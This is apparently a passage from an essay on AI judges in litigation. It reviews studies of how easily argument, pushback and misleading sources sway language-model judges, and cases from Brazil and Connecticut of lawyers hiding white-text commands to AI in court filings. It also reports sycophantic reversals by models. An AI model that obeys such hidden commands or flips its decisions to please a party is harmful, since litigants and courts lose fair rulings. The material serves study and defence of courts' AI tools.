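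Some of the other countermoves are also poorly suited to a court. Postcode and occupation are hard to change and may help to predict who repays a loan, but neither is a proper reason to rule against a homeowner. If the tribunal changes its model often, two identical claims may get different results a month apart. Bambauer and Zarsky add that frequent changes favour the gamers with the most resources, who can study each new version. Gathering more data looks more promising. For example, a tribunal could ask the tiler's supplier which adhesive he bought.

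Bambauer and Zarsky expect gaming to increase error in most cases, and they doubt that countermoves can restore all of the lost accuracy. But they point out that every way of telling people apart relies on proxies and makes mistakes. A rule that outperforms the alternatives without gaming should be judged by whether it still outperforms them with gaming.

### Three tests for a proxy

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that people overstate the threat of gaming, often to justify keeping an algorithm secret. In their view, gaming does harm only if the algorithm relies on a proxy that loosely tracks what ought to decide the outcome, people can alter that proxy easily enough to make it worthwhile, and altering it leads to a wrong decision.

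The tone of a filing does badly on all three tests. A calm, confident tone is weak evidence of who caused the tiles to crack, and a party can produce it in seconds. If the model responds to tone, some unsound claims will win because of it.

The statutes and past decisions that a party cites are a somewhat better basis for a decision. The law ought to influence the result, and a party can't change what a precedent holds. But a party can choose which precedents to cite, and adding a citation takes almost no effort. Whether this leads to a wrong decision depends on how the model handles citations. If it checks that each one applies, a party that searches harder may find a relevant case that others missed. If it merely responds to the presence of citations, the homeowner's irrelevant consumer statute will help her.

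Documentary evidence usually does best, but it depends on who made the document and when. The tiler can't convincingly alter a text message that the homeowner also has on her phone. For documents that a party makes itself, Cofone and Strandburg use an idea from signalling theory, a branch of game theory. A signal is informative if it is easy to produce for people who have the quality in question and hard for people who lack it. Damp readings are informative because a tiler who tests his floors gets them with little extra effort, while one who doesn't would have to forge them. The certificate of satisfaction is not, because a careless tiler can get a signature as easily as a careful one before any crack could show.

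Cofone and Strandburg also argue that complex models are hard to game, because a party would have to understand how a large number of features combine and then change several of them together. This argument is weaker for an AI judge, because parties write their own filings, whereas the systems Cofone and Strandburg mostly considered, such as credit scores and parole assessments, draw much of their data from records the subject doesn't control. A party that can test drafts on the model also doesn't need to understand it, since each new draft changes many features at once and the party only has to see which draft wins.

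They concede that human judges have one advantage. A judge who notices that people have started wearing suits only to look presentable can discount the suits, but an unmodified algorithm returns the same result for the same input. A language model is a little more flexible, since its operator can tell it to ignore tone and the opposing party can point out a trick during the case. Experiments would be needed to find out whether the model would then ignore the trick.

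### When adaptation helps

A borrower who learns that lenders reward prompt payment may start paying on time purely to improve her credit score. Cofone and Strandburg don't count this as gaming, because she probably also becomes a better risk. Litigation offers similar cases. An employer who learns that an AI judge checks for written warnings before a dismissal may start giving them, and if the law requires such warnings, he now complies with it. A landlord who starts photographing flats at the beginning of each tenancy will give the tribunal better evidence about the deposit.

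Cofone and Strandburg suggest, more controversially, that fooling an algorithm can sometimes correct its mistakes. They imagine a parole algorithm that predicts rearrest for any offence, when the real concern is violent crime. A non-violent prisoner who is likely to be arrested over drugs might lie about her addiction and so get the release she deserved. A court can't condone lying, even when it leads to the right result, but a litigant can sometimes correct a model's mistake honestly, for example by polishing awkward prose that would lead the model to mark down a sound claim.

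The game between Jury and Contestant treats all of these changes as distortions, because it scores Jury on the original features. Suppose the homeowner's claim scores 55 until she finds proof of the date she first used the heating, and 65 afterwards. Her win counts as a mistake in the game, but a court would say that she had proved her case. Similarly, the 200 that sound claimants spent to clear the bar of 80 was not all wasted if some of it went on finding receipts and photographs.

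How parties spend their money depends on relative prices. If gaining 10 points costs 1 through better records and 0.2 through better phrasing, a party who cares only about winning will work on the phrasing. Telling parties that the model gives weight to good records won't change this, so the operator has to make the model less sensitive to phrasing.

### When the other side answers

Contestants in the game never face one another, but in a lawsuit one party's gain is usually the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's tricks. This helps when a party cites an irrelevant statute. It helps less when a phrase happens to sway the AI judge, because the other party may not recognise it as a trick.

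Rules of candour also discourage some moves. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most US states base their own, forbid lawyers from knowingly making false statements of fact or law to a tribunal. They also require lawyers to disclose directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the other side has not. So a lawyer takes a serious risk if she backdates a message, and she can't always leave out a precedent that hurts her client. But these rules don't stop her from filing the draft that scored best if every sentence in her forty drafts is true.

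Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that legal results often depend on the relative quality of each side's work, so when both sides become more productive, each has to do more work to get the same result. The homeowner's $2,400 claim can illustrate this. Suppose that she and the tiler start with an even chance of winning, and that either can spend $300 tuning a filing to the model to gain 20 percentage points, worth $480. Each is $180 better off for tuning, whatever the other does. So both tune, the odds return to even, and together they have spent $600, a quarter of the sum in dispute.

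In this version the two efforts cancel out, and the only harm is the expense. This result requires both sides to have similar costs and similar access to the model. If learning the model's habits costs $2,000, a building firm with 40 such disputes spends $50 on each, while a homeowner with one dispute would spend $2,000 to gain $480. So only the firm tunes its filings, and the homeowner's chance falls to 30%. Even between equally placed parties, the efforts may cancel out only on average, since one side may happen to find a more effective phrase. If the $300 is spent on evidence instead of phrasing, the effort may be worth its cost, because the side the facts favour has more evidence to find.

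According to Curl and colleagues, more than 70% of defendants in US debt-collection suits lose by default because they don't respond, even though many of the suits lack merit. A court could use a model to check undefended claims before granting them, which might protect some of those defendants. But the model would read only the creditor's papers, and a creditor that files thousands of claims can learn what passes the check.

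Curl and colleagues cite discovery, the stage of US litigation in which the parties exchange documents, as an example of efforts that mostly raise costs. Digital search made documents easier to review, but there were also far more of them. Parties could run up the other side's bill by demanding or handing over too much, and the side with higher costs tends to settle on worse terms. One association of defence lawyers estimated that parties produced over 1,000 pages for every page that appeared at trial. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is limited and that it is hard to say what digitisation itself caused.

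They also expect human judges' limited capacity to discourage excessive filing, since judges who receive too many filings will take longer to decide or delegate more of the work. An AI judge would discourage it less because it can read far more than a person can. A tribunal could impose page limits instead, which would stop both sides from adding volume, though each could still test many versions of a filing within the limit.

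## Experiments on how far argument sways model judges

The game between Jury and Contestant assumes that a party knows how much it will gain from each change to its features. Nobody knows this in advance about a language model that reads legal argument, so researchers have to measure the model's persuadability, or how far its decision depends on the quality of the advocacy when the case stays the same. If no argument could change a model's decision, parties would gain nothing by rewriting their filings for it.

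### Four advocates and twenty judges

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Oisin Suttle and David Lillis had language models argue and decide appeals. They used 15 real disputes, five each from the US federal appeals courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Every case had at least one dissenting judge, which suggests that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each model wrote several arguments for each side, none longer than 300 words, and was told to be honest and faithful to the facts.

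For each trial, the researchers picked a case at random and drew one argument for each side, always from two different advocates. They gave the same papers to 20 judge set-ups, using models that ranged from large commercial ones to small open ones. Most models were used in two set-ups, one with more reasoning before the answer and one with less. The experiment produced about 24,000 decisions.

The random draw separates the effect of advocacy from that of the merits, because each advocate represents the stronger side about as often as the weaker one. Suppose a judge would find for the homeowner with the cracked tiles in 80% of runs, whoever wrote her filing. An advocate who represents her in half the runs and the tiler in the other half would win 80% of the runs for her and 20% of the runs for him, or 50% overall. If the advocate's skill adds 10 points on either side, those rates rise to 90%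 and 30%, and the overall rate rises to 60%.

Suttle and Lillis score persuadability as the distance from 50%. For two advocates who win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* trials against each other, the score is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

The judge in the example would score 0.10, and a judge whose decisions depended entirely on the advocate would score 0.50.

All 20 judges scored significantly above zero. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate (usually GPT-5.1) met the weakest (usually GPT-4o), it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The large commercial models were among the less persuadable judges, with average scores of roughly 0.10 to 0.13, while the two DeepSeek judges scored 0.16 to 0.20. Giving a large commercial model more time to reason usually lowered its score slightly.

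### Two reasons for a low score

A judge can score low either because it sticks to its own view of the case or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one and decides more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis ran further tests to distinguish these explanations. In one, they reversed the order in which the judge read the two sides. In another, they had the judge decide on the facts alone, then gave it one argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had rejected, with no reply from the other side. They ran this one-sided test both in a new conversation and in one that already contained the judge's first decision.

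| Judge | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Result changed when order reversed | Changed by one-sided argument, starting afresh | Changed by one-sided argument, after its own decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
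| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

*This is Gemini 3.1 Pro in the last three columns. Where a model had two reasoning settings, the figures are for the higher one, except for GPT-5-nano. The first column covers advocates who saw only the facts and the legal question.

GPT-5-nano probably had the lowest score in the first column because it could not compare the arguments, not because it was the most independent judge. Reversing the order of the papers changed its result in 58% of trials, and a one-sided argument usually changed its decision. The low scores of Gemini and GPT-5.1 are better evidence of independence, since both models mostly kept the same decisions in every test.

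Some of the changes after reordering may just be variation between runs. With no arguments to read, the Gemini judge gave its more common answer 92% of the time. Two runs of such a judge could disagree up to 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so the order of the papers may have had little to do with the 11% of its answers that changed. The same calculation for GPT-5-nano gives at most 40%, well below the 58% that changed.

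### Legal substance or style

GPT-5.1 may have won by noticing legal points that GPT-4o missed, in which case the judges were responding to the merits. But if it won by phrasing the same points more attractively, the judges were treating style as a proxy for merit, and litigants could game them the same way.

Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the two by varying what the advocates knew. The advocates always saw the facts and the legal question, and in half of the trials they also saw a summary of the arguments from the real case. If content is what persuades, the summary should help a weak advocate most and narrow the gap. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but only slightly, and no single difference was statistically significant.

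They also set GPT-4o with the hints against GPT-4o without them, and did the same with GPT-5.1. Four judges heard each contest. The version with hints won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. If the match-ups were independent, this would happen by chance only once in 256 tries, but they involved only two advocates and the same small set of cases, so they were not fully independent. Still, legal content seems to have made some difference.

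The comparison between countries gives weak support to the same conclusion. Models have probably learned much more American law than Irish law. If legal content persuades, a judge should respond more to the quality of an argument when it has learned enough law to assess it. Persuadability was lower for the Irish cases than for the American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, which covered each judge with and without the hints. But the difference was significant in only 13 of the 40, and there were only five cases per country. One could also have predicted the opposite, because a judge that has learned the law well needs less help from the advocates.

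The past-case argument depends on models and people finding different things persuasive, which the experiment tested on a small scale. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair supporting the same side of the same case, and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the model judges did. Neither ranked GPT-4o's last, although the model judges consistently ranked them least persuasive. Something in the arguments may therefore have swayed the models without impressing the graduates. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, and about 90 agreements would be expected by chance.

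Some habits also correlated with winning before one judge and losing before another. When the two sides made different numbers of points, the side with more won 59% of the time before one small Qwen judge, but 43% before one of the Gemini 3 Pro set-ups. A litigant who knew which model would decide the case could add or drop points to suit it. But these are only correlations, and the advocates who made fewer points may have made better ones.

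Emotional appeals look like an unreliable tactic. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models decide 500 invented US criminal cases as jurors with various backgrounds and political views, both with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. For most models, the statement left about 70–80% of verdicts unchanged, and 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average. With Gemini 3 Flash, the statement helped the defendant in 15% of decisions and hurt in 5%. With Claude Opus 4.6, it helped in 8% and hurt in 14%. A defendant would therefore apparently need to know which model was deciding the case before pleading for sympathy. However, these were simulated jurors, and a persuasive legal argument might have worked better.

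Misleading legal sources may be more effective. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about EU legislation and gave them subtly altered source texts, for example with changes to when a rule took effect or where it applied. The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading material, but they tended to trust it too much, and the larger models were more susceptible. The test had no opposing party who could produce the correct text, and a lawyer who altered a statute would be committing fraud. But the models also struggled to tell useful citations from misleading ones, so the more ordinary danger is a genuine source that doesn't apply, like the homeowner's consumer statute.

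### How persuadable a judge should be

A persuadability score of zero would be a fault in any judge. Suppose a judge is inclined to find for the homeowner until the tiler's lawyer points out that the adhesive needs three weeks to cure and that the homeowner waited only sixteen days. A judge who could not be persuaded by this would get the case wrong and deny the tiler a real hearing. Suttle and Lillis note that the duty to hear both sides has historically rested on both accuracy and fairness.

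But if a judge always sides with the better advocate, the rulings reflect only the difference in the advocates' skill. Suttle and Lillis do not propose a correct score. They regard how much persuadability is too much as a political question, because the answer determines how the justice system treats people who argue their cases badly.

The experiment also had no human judges. If experienced judges would also have favoured the GPT-5.1 advocate over the GPT-4o advocate 72% of the time, the GPT-5.1 judge would be no worse than they are on this measure. Using split appeals probably makes the models look easier to persuade than they would be on a typical caseload, where the law often clearly favours one side. But the advocates did not test their drafts on the judges, so the results measure the effect of generally better advocacy. A party that tailored its argument to a particular model might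 gain more.

### The same question twenty times

The American cases came from a collection that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built for *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* to test whether a model gives the same answer when asked exactly the same question again. They condensed 500 split decisions of the US federal appeals courts into short summaries with changed names, and asked each of three models 20 times which party should win each case. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, to zero.

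Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave at least one inconsistent answer on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. This measure is strict, since a question counts as unstable even if 19 of 20 answers favor the same party. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. All three models date from 2024, but newer models are also inconsistent. When Suttle and Lillis asked newer models to decide on the facts alone, the models gave their more common answer between 71% and 97% of the time.

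If a clerk runs an AI judge only once, the output may not show that the case was close. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman criticise chat interfaces for presenting a single answer and hiding how much the answers vary. They also suspect that judges will turn to models mostly in hard cases, where the models are more likely to fail. A litigant who has privately run the case 20 times may know better than the tribunal how uncertain the result is.

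The instability was mostly specific to each model. All three models answered inconsistently on only 24 of the 500 questions, about twice as many as would be expected by chance. A party that practises on one model may therefore misjudge which cases are close calls for another. Practising on the wrong model would still be of some use, since any two of the models agreed on the winner 70–79% of the time. Each model agreed with the court only 46–54% of the time, close to chance, though the court's judges had split on these cases.

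### Reversal after pushback

A model that reliably repeats its answer may still change it when somebody objects. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested this outside the law by having GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each judge which of two chatbot responses was better, for 100 pairs. When the researchers repeated the question, 2 of 200 decisions changed, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. When they argued for the response that the model had rejected, 49% of decisions flipped. The most effective challenge was to claim that outside experts disagreed, which reversed 74%.

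A second version of the test makes these figures harder to interpret. In it, the researchers chose which response to argue for without regard to the model's first decision, so about half of the challenges supported that decision. The model changed its decision 19.4% of the time, and it moved towards the recommended response no more often than away from it. This implies that arguing for the rejected response worked only about 18% of the time, compared with 49% in the first version. The experiment shows that objections can make a judge model change its decision, but not that a party could reliably steer it.

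The last column of the table gives some evidence from law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its decisions when it read a one-sided argument afresh, but 55% when such an argument came as a reply to its decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. GPT-5.1 changed its decision slightly less often when the argument came as a reply, so the weakness varies by model.

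A tribunal can largely avoid this problem through its procedure. If a party could object to a draft decision in the conversation where the model wrote it, the party might win just by objecting. A tribunal that wants comments on a draft could instead collect them from both sides and give them to a fresh copy of the model, which would have no earlier decision of its own to reverse.

### Probing with twenty drafts

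Suppose the homeowner runs her statement through a copy of the AI judge, loses, and starts rewriting it. If each redraft independently has a 2% chance of winning, the chance that 20 redrafts all fail is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so she has about a 33% chance of finding one that wins. If each redraft has a 15% chance, 20 of them give her a 96% chance. Even a fairly robust model could be vulnerable to someone who can easily keep trying.

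These percentages are invented, and real redrafts are not independent because they share the same facts and law. In an extreme case, 15% of losing claims might be so close to winning that any redraft would succeed, while no redraft could win the rest. The average chance of success per redraft would still be 15%, but 20 redrafts would win only 15% of the claims instead of 96%. Most caseloads probably fall between these two cases. A party can also do better than with independent attempts by keeping whatever helped in one draft and building on it in the next.

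A model whose answers vary between runs can also mislead her. Suppose that all 20 of her drafts are equally good and each wins in 15% of runs. If she runs each draft once, she again has a 96% chance of seeing at least one win. But a draft that won would still have only a 15% chance once she filed it, which she could discover by running it repeatedly.

She also has to guess what the tiler will say. If she tests her drafts without any reply, she is repeating the one-sided experiment, in which a single argument changed 93% of the Qwen judge's decisions. In his real reply, the tiler may point out that her best passage is irrelevant or raise a fact she left out. If his reply defeats half of the drafts that won in her private tests, her 33% chance falls to about 17%. She can have a model write likely replies and test against those, but they won't include a text message she doesn't know he kept.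 The tiler can also probe the judge model himself.

If a litigant asks a chatbot to act as her lawyer and predict whether she will win, its answer may be too encouraging. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models that give legal advice, found that the models may adopt a client's account of events or invent support for it. The litigant would do better to copy the tribunal's own prompt, if she can get it.

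### Tactics in simulated litigation

Parties can also gain an advantage through procedure. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates a lawsuit in which two software agents take turns choosing from 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. Coded rules determine which moves are available and what they cost. The judge is a set of fixed probabilities and reads no arguments. The permissive version grants 65% of motions, while the strict version grants 35% and is more likely to impose sanctions.

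Badhe compared four kinds of agent. One that learned its moves by trial and error won 74% of the time, with settlements counting as half a win. One that learned which general tactic to use and left the details to GPT-4o won 57%. GPT-4o on its own won 43%, and a set of hand-written rules won 25%.

In one recorded game, the plaintiff uses the kind of tactic that worries Badhe. It requests documents from ten people, offers to settle, and then requests documents from twelve people and from eight. Each request is moderate enough to avoid a penalty, but together they run up the defendant's costs and make the settlement offer more attractive. The rules allow every move, and the sequence puts pressure on the defendant however weak the claim is.

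The most successful agent was directly rewarded in training for increasing its opponent's burden, so it is not very surprising that agents used such tactics. The agents that applied the most procedural pressure were GPT-4o and the hand-written rules, the two that Badhe had not trained. Although the paper claims that stricter sanctions reliably reduce exploitation, the average exploitation score barely changed, from 24.6 at the lowest sanction setting to 25.7 at the highest.

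A simulation like this can show that a set of rules permits a harmful sequence of moves, so a tribunal could use one to look for loopholes before adopting new procedures. Because the results depend on costs and probabilities that the designer chose, they cannot show how often real parties would use those loopholes or how much harm would result. Badhe acknowledges that the work uses no real court data and does not examine how judges would respond to such tactics.

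## Hidden instructions in court filings

Court files now contain direct evidence of one kind of gaming by real litigants, which simulated lawsuits cannot provide. In 2026, judges in Brazil and the United States punished people for hiding instructions to AI systems in their filings. The tools at issue mostly helped judges and lawyers read and draft documents, and the American court did not use AI to review filings. A hidden instruction could have more influence if an AI judge drafted rulings and a clerk only glanced over them.

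### Why a model may obey a document

A language model reading a court filing can mistake part of it for an order. *Nota Técnica 0004183-33.2026.2.00.0000* (2026), from Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the country's courts, explains that the model receives its operator's instructions and the filing as one stream of text. The model has to work out from the text itself which sentences are orders and which are material to analyse. This is harder for the model than for a clerk, who would know that a slip of paper in a case file saying "grant this claim" did not come from the judge.

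The model can still read text that is hidden from people. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin explains to fellow lawyers in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso that most systems extract the characters stored in a file and do not look at the page as a reader would, so the colour of the type makes no difference. He compares the model to a handwriting expert who finds, among the papers, a note with instructions to certify a signature as genuine.

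Hidden instructions can have effects that are harder to notice than a wrong verdict. The CNJ's examples include a distorted summary, a missing argument and a change in a case's priority. A judge who reads the summary and decides the case personally may never learn that an argument was missing. The CNJ therefore does not consider it enough to require that a human make the final decision. The human also needs logs, references to sources and warnings about suspicious content.

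### Parauapebas and the question of the target

On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, decided an ordinary employment claim. A man said he had worked for three years without being formally registered as an employee, and his lawyers valued the claim at about R$842,500. The employer never responded. The lawyers' petition contained an instruction to AI, in white type on a white background, to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other command the AI received.

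The court used Galileu, a generative AI tool developed by the regional labour court of Rio Grande do Sul and now shared by Brazil's labour courts. The AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026) reproduces that court's account in translation. Galileu detected the hidden passage, alerted the user and excluded the passage from its processing. The judge, Luiz Carlos de Araújo Santos Junior, examined the text himself before deciding what to do.

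Other accounts give people more of the credit for finding the hidden line. Lerer, in *When Text Became a Weapon*, describes a clerk revealing it by changing the colour of the type, and Sagin writes that the court noticed irregularities in the document. These accounts are compatible if Galileu flagged the document and a person confirmed the finding. But the fullest account of Galileu's success comes from the court that built it, and one detection doesn't show how many hidden passages the tool misses.

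The line's wording makes most sense as an instruction to an AI tool that the employer's lawyer might use to draft a defence, because contesting a petition and challenging the documents attached to it are the defendant's job. Commentators often describe the line instead as an attack on the court's AI. The judge found that the lawyers meant to affect any AI "used by the opposing party or by the court itself" (in the translation quoted in Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*), and so to obtain either a weak defence or a biased draft judgment.

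A hidden command aimed at the opponent also matters for AI judges. If the opposing lawyer relies on a model to find weak points in a filing, the command could weaken the reply without directly affecting the judge model.

Santos Junior fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250 (roughly $16,000), and reported them to the state bar and to the regional labour court's oversight office. The law allowed a fine of up to 20%. According to Sagin, the judge weighed the seriousness of the conduct and the need for deterrence against the lack of actual harm, since the employer had filed no defence that the command could have affected.

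Two parts of the reasoning are likely to matter in later cases. First, Brazil's procedural code normally leaves it to the bar to discipline lawyers, but Santos Junior held that this protection is for legitimate representation and that a lawyer who acts as an "agent of sabotage" loses it. He did not blame the client, who had not drafted the petition and lacked the technical knowledge to plant such a command, and whose claim partly succeeded. Second, he held that the wrong was complete once the lawyers filed a document containing the command, so the court did not need to show that any AI had read or obeyed it.

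### More cases in Brazil

The target is much clearer in a case reported in July 2026, because only a court could have carried out the hidden command. A worker had appealed to the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, the regional labour court for Bahia, and the end of his appeal contained a command in white type to grant all of its requests. The court treated the command as bad-faith litigation and an affront to the dignity of justice, imposed a fine, and called for disciplinary and criminal inquiries. The OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* reports that Galileu found the text, but it is a short AI-generated entry in an incident database and is weaker evidence than the ruling.

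Other Brazilian authorities have acted before any final finding of wrongdoing. *Prompt injection em petições judiciais* (2026), a proposal for a formal opinion by the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros, a national lawyers' institute, mentions a civil court in São Paulo that ordered a lawyer to explain hidden instructions in a petition. In Rondônia, the state bar provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation for using prompt injection. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that the bar's president acted based on a public court decision, before the court's formal notice arrived, and that the bar's council still had to confirm the suspension.

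Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most questions of federal law, searched its own files for hidden instructions. The CNJ reports that the court found petitions containing prompt injections and began cataloging them to support procedural sanctions and administrative and criminal inquiries.

Courts had some warning of this. In November 2025 Rondônia's state court (TJRO) published *Segurança de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial no contexto judiciário*, a technical note on preventing malicious commands in documents. That month Judge Scott Schlegel, who sits on a Louisiana appeal court, also warned about hidden prompts in filings. The guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised in October 2025, mentions "white text", which is text in a document that a computer can read but a person cannot see.

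### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

The American case shows that a court can punish a litigant for hiding a command to AI even though no AI reviews its filings. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations, discrimination and other matters. After a court clerk denied one of his requests, he hid text in tiny white type in a July 2026 filing, telling any AI model that reviewed the document to agree with it and correct the clerk's decision.

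*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader Jr. found the hidden command after noticing unusual white space while reading the filings on paper. According to Mondaq, he denied the motion after reading a printed copy. The Connecticut courts do not use AI to review filings, so the command had no effect on the ruling.

Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him not to conceal text. Elliott then hid more messages, which were jokes rather than commands to an AI. In one, filed on the morning of the hearing, he greeted the court and wrote that he hoped it could not see the message. He told the court he had been auditing its systems because some orders consisted only of the word "DENIED" and he wanted to know whether anybody was reading his filings.

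Elliott developed this defence in an email quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. He argued that either the court used no AI to review filings and nobody would find the text, or an AI came across it and the audit had succeeded. But an AI could also have obeyed the command, and Elliott could have won a motion he should have lost without anyone noticing. An audit also didn't need to ask for a result in his favour. His suspicion that nobody was reading is easier to understand, and a court could reduce such suspicions by giving short reasons and stating whether it uses AI.

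Spader did not believe the explanation. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes at length from his decision of 6 August. The decision rests on the idea that a filing communicates with both the court and the opponent, and that what they see should match what the filer wrote. He compared the hidden command to an ex parte communication, in which one party addresses the judge without the other party's knowledge and so denies that party the chance to respond. 404 Media reports that he also compared it to arranging for an automated agent to communicate secretly with a juror during a trial. Elliott could have addressed any AI in visible words, and Spader took the concealment as evidence of bad intent.

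The comparison also explains why it didn't matter that the court did not use AI to review filings. Spader wrote that "the wrong lies in the attempt", reasoning that a concealed falsehood is improper even if the person it was meant to deceive never reads it. He added that opposing counsel or anyone else might have given the filing to a model. In support, he cited the Parauapebas decision, using a working translation he had produced with Google's Gemini.

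Connecticut's newly adopted rule on AI in court filings was of little help. It requires people to verify what an AI produces, mainly because models invent cases, but Elliott had tampered with what an AI might read. Spader therefore relied on the older duties of good faith and candour and on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings.

The sanction was mild. Elliott's lawsuit continues, but he must bring his filings to the court on paper instead of submitting them electronically. Spader considered this the narrowest measure that would reliably stop the conduct, and the law firm Alston & Bird notes that it preserves Elliott's access to the courts. He may still use AI to prepare his filings if he checks the results. Elliott objected that clerks scan paper filings, so hidden text might still end up in the electronic record.

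### One run of ChatGPT

None of these rulings shows whether the hidden text would have worked on a model asked to decide the case. 404 Media tested this informally by uploading Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asking for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When the reporters asked whether the document contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT answered that it had noticed the text and ignored it.

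This is mildly reassuring, but it was a single run on a motion that the judge also denied. Suppose a model would deny the same motion 95% of the time without the hidden text and 60% of the time with it. The text would be dangerously effective, but a single test would still probably end in a denial. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to submit both versions of the motion many times and compare the results. A better test would also include motions that could reasonably be decided either way.

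ChatGPT's statement that it had ignored the text is also weak evidence. It came only after the reporters asked about an injection, and a model's explanation of its own answer can be wrong. The statement does show that the model could identify the text when asked, which would be useful for screening.

Sagin concludes from the wider evidence that newer models increasingly resist simple injections but that none is immune. A tribunal would need test results for its own model and prompt, because a court tool may handle documents differently from a public chatbot.

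### What the reported cases cannot reveal

Every case here is a failed attempt that somebody detected. If a hidden command had worked perfectly, the judge would have received a slanted summary or draft, and the file would have looked normal. The lack of reported successes therefore does not show whether such commands usually fail or often succeed.

The number of cases is just as hard to interpret. A court that finds 10 hidden commands in a year may have caught all of them, or it may have caught 5% of 200. The number could also rise because courts have started looking. The Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros says the number of hidden commands in petitions is growing, but it cites recent press reports and gives no count. The cases that come to light are probably also the clumsier ones. The Parauapebas command contained a spelling mistake, and Elliott's left gaps on the page that a careful reader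 could see.

Courts could estimate how often filings contain hidden instructions by searching a random sample of old filings, including those that nobody suspected. Brazil is well placed to do this because the CNJ's national repository held about 3.6 billion documents as plain text in 2023, according to Sagin. The search at the Superior Court of Justice is a start, but the CNJ doesn't say how many petitions were examined or how many contained hidden instructions. Even a complete search would find only the kinds of concealment that the court knew to look for.

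Measuring how often these commands succeed would take another step. For each filing that contained a command, the court could run its tool on the document as filed and again with the command removed, then compare the summaries or drafts. It would have to use the version of the tool in service at the time. This would reveal successes that no judge or party had noticed, which press reports and sanctions cannot do.

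People also hide instructions in documents in other settings where they expect a model to read them. Alston & Bird describe hidden commands in job applicants' résumés as routine, though they give no figure. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding such commands in 17 research preprints from 14 institutions, apparently in case reviewers handed their work to an AI. Nikkei could count them because the preprints were public. Neither source reports how often the commands worked.

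Neither setting is a good guide to how common hidden commands are in court. A job applicant sends many copies of one document, no opponent inspects them, and the usual penalty is a rejection the applicant might have received anyway. A litigant's filing stays on the record under a name, and the other side has reason to examine it. Attempts are therefore probably rarer per document in court, but each is probably worth more, since a single filing may decide a claim worth hundreds of thousands.

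### Screening and the size of the fine

Hidden text is unusually easy to screen for because the file contains text that the page doesn't display. Sagin recommends a check that any lawyer can do by hand by copying the whole document into a plain text editor and reading what appears. The CNJ wants courts to automate such checks, separate visible text from suspicious content, treat every filing as untrusted data and filter their tools' output. By August 2026, the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) was already using machines it had bought for AI processing to analyse prompt injection, according to its *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia* (2026).

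Brazilian authorities disagree somewhat on how much to rely on such software. CIJMG (2026), a technical note from the judicial intelligence centre in Minas Gerais, calls the judge's own conduct in using AI the most effective barrier. The Connecticut case partly supports this, since Spader caught the hidden text by reading a printed page of the filing carefully, when no software was checking for it. But a judge who reads only a model's summary never sees the odd white space, so human review works best against hidden text when software has flagged the text first. Sagin doubts that most Brazilian courts had such software when he wrote, and he warns lawyers not to assume that the systems are too sophisticated to be fooled.

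Whether a fine deters depends on the chance of being caught. In Parauapebas the claim was worth R$842,500 and the fine was R$84,250. Suppose that the lawyers stood to receive 30% of whatever their client won, that the claim would succeed or fail as a whole, and that a hidden command would raise its chance of success by 10 percentage points. If nobody detects it, the command is worth 0.1 × 0.3 × R$842,500, or about R$25,300, to the lawyers. If *d* is the chance of detection, and detection removes the advantage, the command pays only while

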